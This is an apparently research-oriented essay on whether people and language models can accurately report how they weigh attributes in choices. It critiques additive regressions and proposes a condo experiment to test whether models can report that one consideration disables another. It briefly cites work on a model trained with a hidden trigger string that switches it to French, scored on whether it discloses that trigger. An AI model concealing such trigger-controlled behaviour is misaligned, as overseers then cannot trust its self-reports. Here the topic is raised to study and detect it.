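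*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's view with the more optimistic view of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data, especially when combined with other evidence.

In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options with several attributes and then report how they had made their choices (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*). Accuracy varied considerably, but people were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the correlation between people's reported and measured weights in this research was about 0.80, the highest anyone has found.

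In one study in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents' ratings of seven school attributes correlated with the weights measured from their choices of school at only 0.39 on average, compared with 0.54 for a language model's reports and choices. The paper cites a normal range of 0.40 to 0.70 for correlations between weights measured in different ways. The language model's correlation is within this range, so some of the mismatch may come from using two methods of measurement.

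The parents' stated weights would still have led to the same choice in about 84% of cases. Somebody can be wrong about several weights and still predict most of their choices correctly, because small errors change the choice only when the options are close. Similarly, a regression can predict a model's choices well without having found the right weights.

Plunkett and colleagues say that, after training, their models were about as accurate as people. This compares models trained on correct reports with the best result found for people, who had no such training. Before training, the models' accuracy was closer to that of the parents.

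### What an additive regression can't detect

The three studies that compare models' reports with regressions all use an additive rule. Plunkett and colleagues built additivity into their agents, so it is the right rule for those agents. Atkinson and colleagues did the same and mention this as a limitation. Freedman and Toni didn't train their models to follow any rule, but their main regression is also additive.

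Suppose a researcher used such a regression to measure the weights of a promise and coercion. As before, the model's log-odds of recommending "go" are 4 for a free promise and 0 for the other three combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the regression, with a constant term, gives the promise a coefficient of about 1.1 and coercion about −1.1. These coefficients are smaller than the Shapley credits of 2 and −2 because the regression fits probabilities, but they mislead in the same way.

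Now suppose the model correctly reports that a promise counts for a lot, that a coerced promise counts for nothing, and that coercion isn't itself a reason to stay. The researcher would conclude that the model had exaggerated the promise's weight and overlooked the coercion. If the model instead gave the promise a weight of 50 and coercion a weight of −50, its report would match the regression perfectly but misdescribe the rule.

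The format of the questions also prevented a model that treats coercion as a disabler from answering correctly. Plunkett and colleagues asked for one number per attribute, and Freedman and Toni asked for either one attribute or one score per attribute.

Freedman and Toni test two alternatives to the main regression in their appendix. The first gives separate coefficients to a difference of one grade, such as low to medium, and a difference of two. A difference of two grades can then count for more or less than twice as much as a difference of one, but the regression still adds up the contributions of the attributes.

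The second can represent interactions. It looks up how often the model chose A in the training problems that had exactly the same combination of differences, and mixes this rate with the first alternative's prediction:

estimated probability of A = (*k* + λ*p*₀) / (*n* + λ)

*n* is the number of answers for that combination, *k* is the number that chose A, *p*₀ is the additive prediction, and λ controls how far the estimate moves towards *p*₀. For example, if the model chose A in all 6 answers, *p*₀ is 0.6 and λ is 10, then the estimate is (6 + 6)/16 = 0.75.

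The three rules gave almost identical results. They predicted 80.4%, 80.5% and 80.6% of choices, and their most important attributes matched the model's answers in 61.0%, 60.9% and 60.5% of cases. This is some evidence that the attributes didn't interact much in these problems.

It is weak evidence about interactions in general. Four attributes with these grades allow 464 combinations of differences that involve a trade-off. The 400 training problems can cover most of these only thinly, even counting the versions with the labels swapped, and for a combination that never appeared, the estimate is just the additive prediction. More importantly, the attributes are all ordinary benefits, such as efficacy and safety. Each is a reason to choose a drug, and a difference in one doesn't normally stop the other from counting. A model could add up such benefits almost perfectly and still treat coercion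 as a disabler.

The human study by Morris and colleagues is less restricted, because its method allows for different strategies of choice. For example, someone who always takes the cheapest flat isn't adding up weights, and should say so to report their choice correctly. Researchers studying language models could take the same approach.

### An experiment on disabling

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model can report that one consideration disabled another. The closest may be *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), which trained models to avoid certain ingredients. Training on examples increased compliance from 4% to 90%, but the models' score for listing their constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Such a constraint overrides any reason to use an ingredient, but it isn't a case of one fact cancelling another. The models were better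 at reporting on individual ingredients than at listing them, which suggests that a test of disabling should include specific questions as well as open ones.

The method of random preferences could fill the gap. Suppose that an agent called Macbeth adds 4 to a condo's score for a balcony unless the condo has a blue door, and that the door has no other effect. Another agent, Banquo, always adds 2 for a balcony and subtracts 2 for a blue door. If half of the condos have a balcony and, independently, half have a blue door, an additive regression gives the balcony a weight of 2 and the door a weight of −2 for both agents. Common sense would not help a model guess either rule.

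The researcher would train a model on both agents' choices and then check that it had learned the difference between them. The simplest check is to have it choose between two condos without balconies that differ only in door colour. The model should be indifferent when choosing for Macbeth and avoid the blue door when choosing for Banquo. In a regression on the model's choices, an extra term for condos with both a balcony and a blue door should have a coefficient of −4 for Macbeth and 0 for Banquo. If it doesn't, the model hasn't learned to disregard the balcony when the door is blue, so its reports can't be used to test whether it knows that it does this.

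In new conversations, she would then ask the model how much a balcony counts with and without a blue door, and how much a blue door counts without a balcony. The correct answers are 0, 4 and 0 for Macbeth, and 2, 2 and −2 for Banquo. The last question has to specify that there is no balcony because, with one, Macbeth's blue door lowers the score by 4 but has no weight of its own, so either −4 or 0 could be a reasonable answer.

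She should also ask an open question about what matters to each agent, before the specific questions suggest an answer. She should score separately whether the model mentions the balcony and whether it mentions the condition. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) has a similar rubric for a model trained to answer in French whenever a certain string appears in the prompt. It has one score for mentioning French and another for mentioning that a hidden trigger controls it, although the main results don't use the second.

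As a control, the original model should answer the same questions, to show how often it guesses correctly. Other agents could have attenuators, such as a blue door that halves the value of the balcony, to test whether the model distinguishes these from disablers. The model should also be large enough to report additive weights accurately, since otherwise failure on Macbeth's rule would show little about disabling.

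If the model gave Banquo's answers for both agents, it would be reporting the best additive summary of Macbeth's preferences, much as an additive regression does. Correct answers for both agents would show that the model can report how a condition changes the weight of a reason. It might reach those answers by imagining the choices in each case and comparing them, but they would be just as accurate.

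Even if the model answered correctly, the researcher couldn't tell whether the blue door disables the balcony as a reason or excludes it, because Macbeth's choices would be the same either way. To find out, the researcher could also train the model on a second kind of judgement, such as how much Macbeth would enjoy each condo. If the balcony still adds to his enjoyment when the door is blue, the door excludes the balcony as a reason for choosing the condo. To be accurate, the model should then report that Macbeth would like the balcony but doesn't let it influence his choice.
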